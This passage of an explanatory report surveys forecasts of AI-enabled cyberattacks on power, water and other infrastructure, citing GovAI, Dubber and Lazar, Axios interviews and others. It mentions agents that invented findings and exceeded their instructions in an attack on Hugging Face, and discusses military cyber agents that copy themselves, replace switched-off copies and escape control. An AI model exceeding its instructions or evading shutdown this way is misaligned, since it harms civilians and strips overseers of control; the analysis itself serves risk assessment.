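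Russian operations against Ukraine were his main evidence. The power cuts of 2015 and 2016 took long preparation and lasted only hours. NotPetya, malware that Russian hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, spread quickly and did enormous damage. The hackers gave up control to get that speed and intensity, and the malware also hit companies around the world, including some in Russia.

AI most clearly helps attackers work faster, as it did with the attacker's programming at Monterrey's water utility. It could also increase intensity if many agents attacked different sites at once. Its effect on control is harder to predict. An attacker could improve control by using the time saved to study the plant more carefully. But agents invent findings and exceed their instructions, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face. Running hundreds of them would leave people less time to check each one.

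This matters most to a state that wants a limited outage, because losing control of it could provoke a war. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes an attacker of this kind, who wants to cause billions of dollars in losses without making U.S. retaliation certain. In one of the paper's scenarios, about 1 million customers lose power. A group that doesn't care about retaliation would need less control, but such groups usually have fewer skilled people.

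GovAI considers the same two kinds of attacker and concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed to prevent it. It thinks AI that let less skilled groups carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, but fear of retaliation seems to restrain them outside an active conflict. GovAI's summary gives no probability for the attack.

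The paper considers attacks costing $10 billion "qualitatively easier" and perhaps more useful as a threshold. At $143 per person per day, $10 billion corresponds to 70 million person-days without power, or 35 million people without power for two days. That is somewhat smaller than the accidental blackout of 2003, which cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. An attack of this size would not have to keep the power off for a week, though that doesn't make it likely.

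### Military agents that copy themselves

Dubber and Lazar think a state could cause a catastrophe by losing control of its own military AI cyber agents, which they define as fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations. They expect states to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water because threatening civilians is a powerful means of coercion. A smaller country might also want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership. Competition would push governments to deploy the agents before testing them fully.

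A cyber agent could keep going by copying itself to other computers, whereas a physical autonomous weapon eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition. Dubber and Lazar suggest it could also spread parts of its model over many machines and replace any that defenders switched off. Defenders could never be sure they had found every copy. The agent might escape during an operation or before anyone had deployed it.

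Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that there is no public evidence that a fully autonomous agent of this kind is in use. They argue that AI tools can already handle every stage of a cyberattack except the last, in which the attacker acts to achieve the goal, and that a reliable program to direct these tools is possible but not yet demonstrated. Running one model across distant computers is also slow and requires heavy communication between them. They regard this as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years.

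The worm that Guan and colleagues built copied itself across a test network without a person directing it, which supports part of the argument. However, each copy of its model ran on a single machine, so the experiment did not test a model split between many computers.

Dubber and Lazar argue that an AI agent carrying out a cyberattack would not be too fragile to work without supervision, because computer networks are easier to understand than a battlefield. Every message on a network follows a published format and carries labels. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion in damage without adapting at all. Their argument is good for an agent moving between office computers but weaker for one that has reached a power station, because a number in a controller's memory often has no label to show which valve it operates. The attack they work through in detail wipes an electoral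 commission's records, which requires no knowledge of physical equipment.

Dubber and Lazar also expect that an agent's size wouldn't necessarily lead to its detection, since thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from large companies before anyone noticed. An agent could plausibly survive for years on neglected servers without ever getting into a utility's equipment network. They recommend network segmentation, manual controls and paper backups, which would limit the damage even if their forecast about copying proved correct.

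### What officials and experts expect

In February 2026, Axios asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was the most certain that an attack of unprecedented scale would happen, perhaps in one year or five. Leon Panetta compared the possible effect to several nuclear bombs. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant, expected at worst blackouts in one or several cities, because attackers would gain nothing by using their best tools on everything at once.

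Several interviewees thought accidental escalation at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Axios's article describes Paul Nakasone's scenario as a state losing control of an agent inside critical systems. But Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a newsletter based on the same interviews, quotes him on "a non-nation-state actor" that loses control of its agents and hits something poorly protected, such as water or food. The quotation is better evidence of what he meant, and it implies a smaller scenario, since a group without the best models would be more likely to stop a local utility than a regional grid.

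Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, expected "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics amplified by autonomy". She thought attackers might feed false data to a company's AI system, which would then do harm while working as designed. Her forecast fits the record best so far. The attacks on American water systems in July relied on exposed controllers and changed passwords, though they aren't evidence that AI amplified anything.

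By November the warnings were more urgent. VandeHei and Allen (2026) spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, business and AI for *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, and all of them expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund, told clients it was investing on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within a year. Fortune reported that Lloyd's had treated its blackout scenario as a 1-in-200 event, or about 0.5% in any year. The two figures measure different things, because an attack on banks or cloud providers could destabilise the economy without causing a blackout.

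The leaders' agreement is also weaker evidence for a regional blackout than it may seem, because they forecast frequent outages, which are much milder. VandeHei and Allen report that most of the recent outages apparently happened because organisations were trying to secure their systems. Inc. Russia, summarising their article, adds that blacking out a region would probably require a state actor, and that the country's many separate utilities could confine the damage to one region.

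Some researchers think AI could remove these limits. The Center for AI Safety argues that AI able to carry out an entire attack on critical infrastructure by itself could be a weapon comparable to nuclear arms, and easier to acquire. According to Tom's Guide, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, considers attacks on power, water or banking plausible within a year and advises people to prepare for two weeks of disruption. Storing some water and cash is sensible even if such an attack is unlikely, because storms also cause outages.

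*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) traces 30 years of similar warnings in exercises and films about cyber catastrophe, including a 1996 study by the research organisation RAND in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its neighbours. Lawson writes that when a war with Iran did come, cyberattacks were the least effective of Iran's responses. He accepts that planning is useful but objects when companies and the press treat an imagined disaster as evidence that a real one is coming. The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust confident claims about when an attack will happen, but they are less informative about AI agents, which did not exist for most of those 30 years.

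Robert Lee of Dragos told the Financial Times that the danger was not as bad as people like to imagine but worse than most realise, according to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*. He thinks talk of catastrophe distracts from the attacks that states and criminals are already carrying out with AI's help. He believes defenders could win but doesn't expect them to.
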